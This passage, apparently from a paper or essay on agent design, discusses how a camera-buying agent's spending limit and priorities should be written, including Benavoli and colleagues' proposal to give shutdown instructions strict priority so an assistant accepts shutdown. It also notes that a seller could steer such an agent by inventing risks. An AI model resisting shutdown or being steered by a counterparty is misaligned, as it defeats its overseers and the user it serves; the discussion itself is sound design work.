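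A limit makes only the agent's refusals believable. The shopper still has reason to hide the $1,000 limit and reveal only a tighter one, such as $500.

How the designer writes the limit also matters. To make an assistant accept shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no success at the task can outweigh it. They suggest that developers' instructions could have the same priority over users'. But strict priority breaks the continuity condition. If the camera agent gave strict priority to minimising the chance of overspending, it would reject an excellent deal because of a one-in-a-million risk of a billing error, and a seller could steer it by inventing such risks. A rule that the agent must never authorise more than $1,000 avoids this problem, because the agent can always be certain of obeying it.
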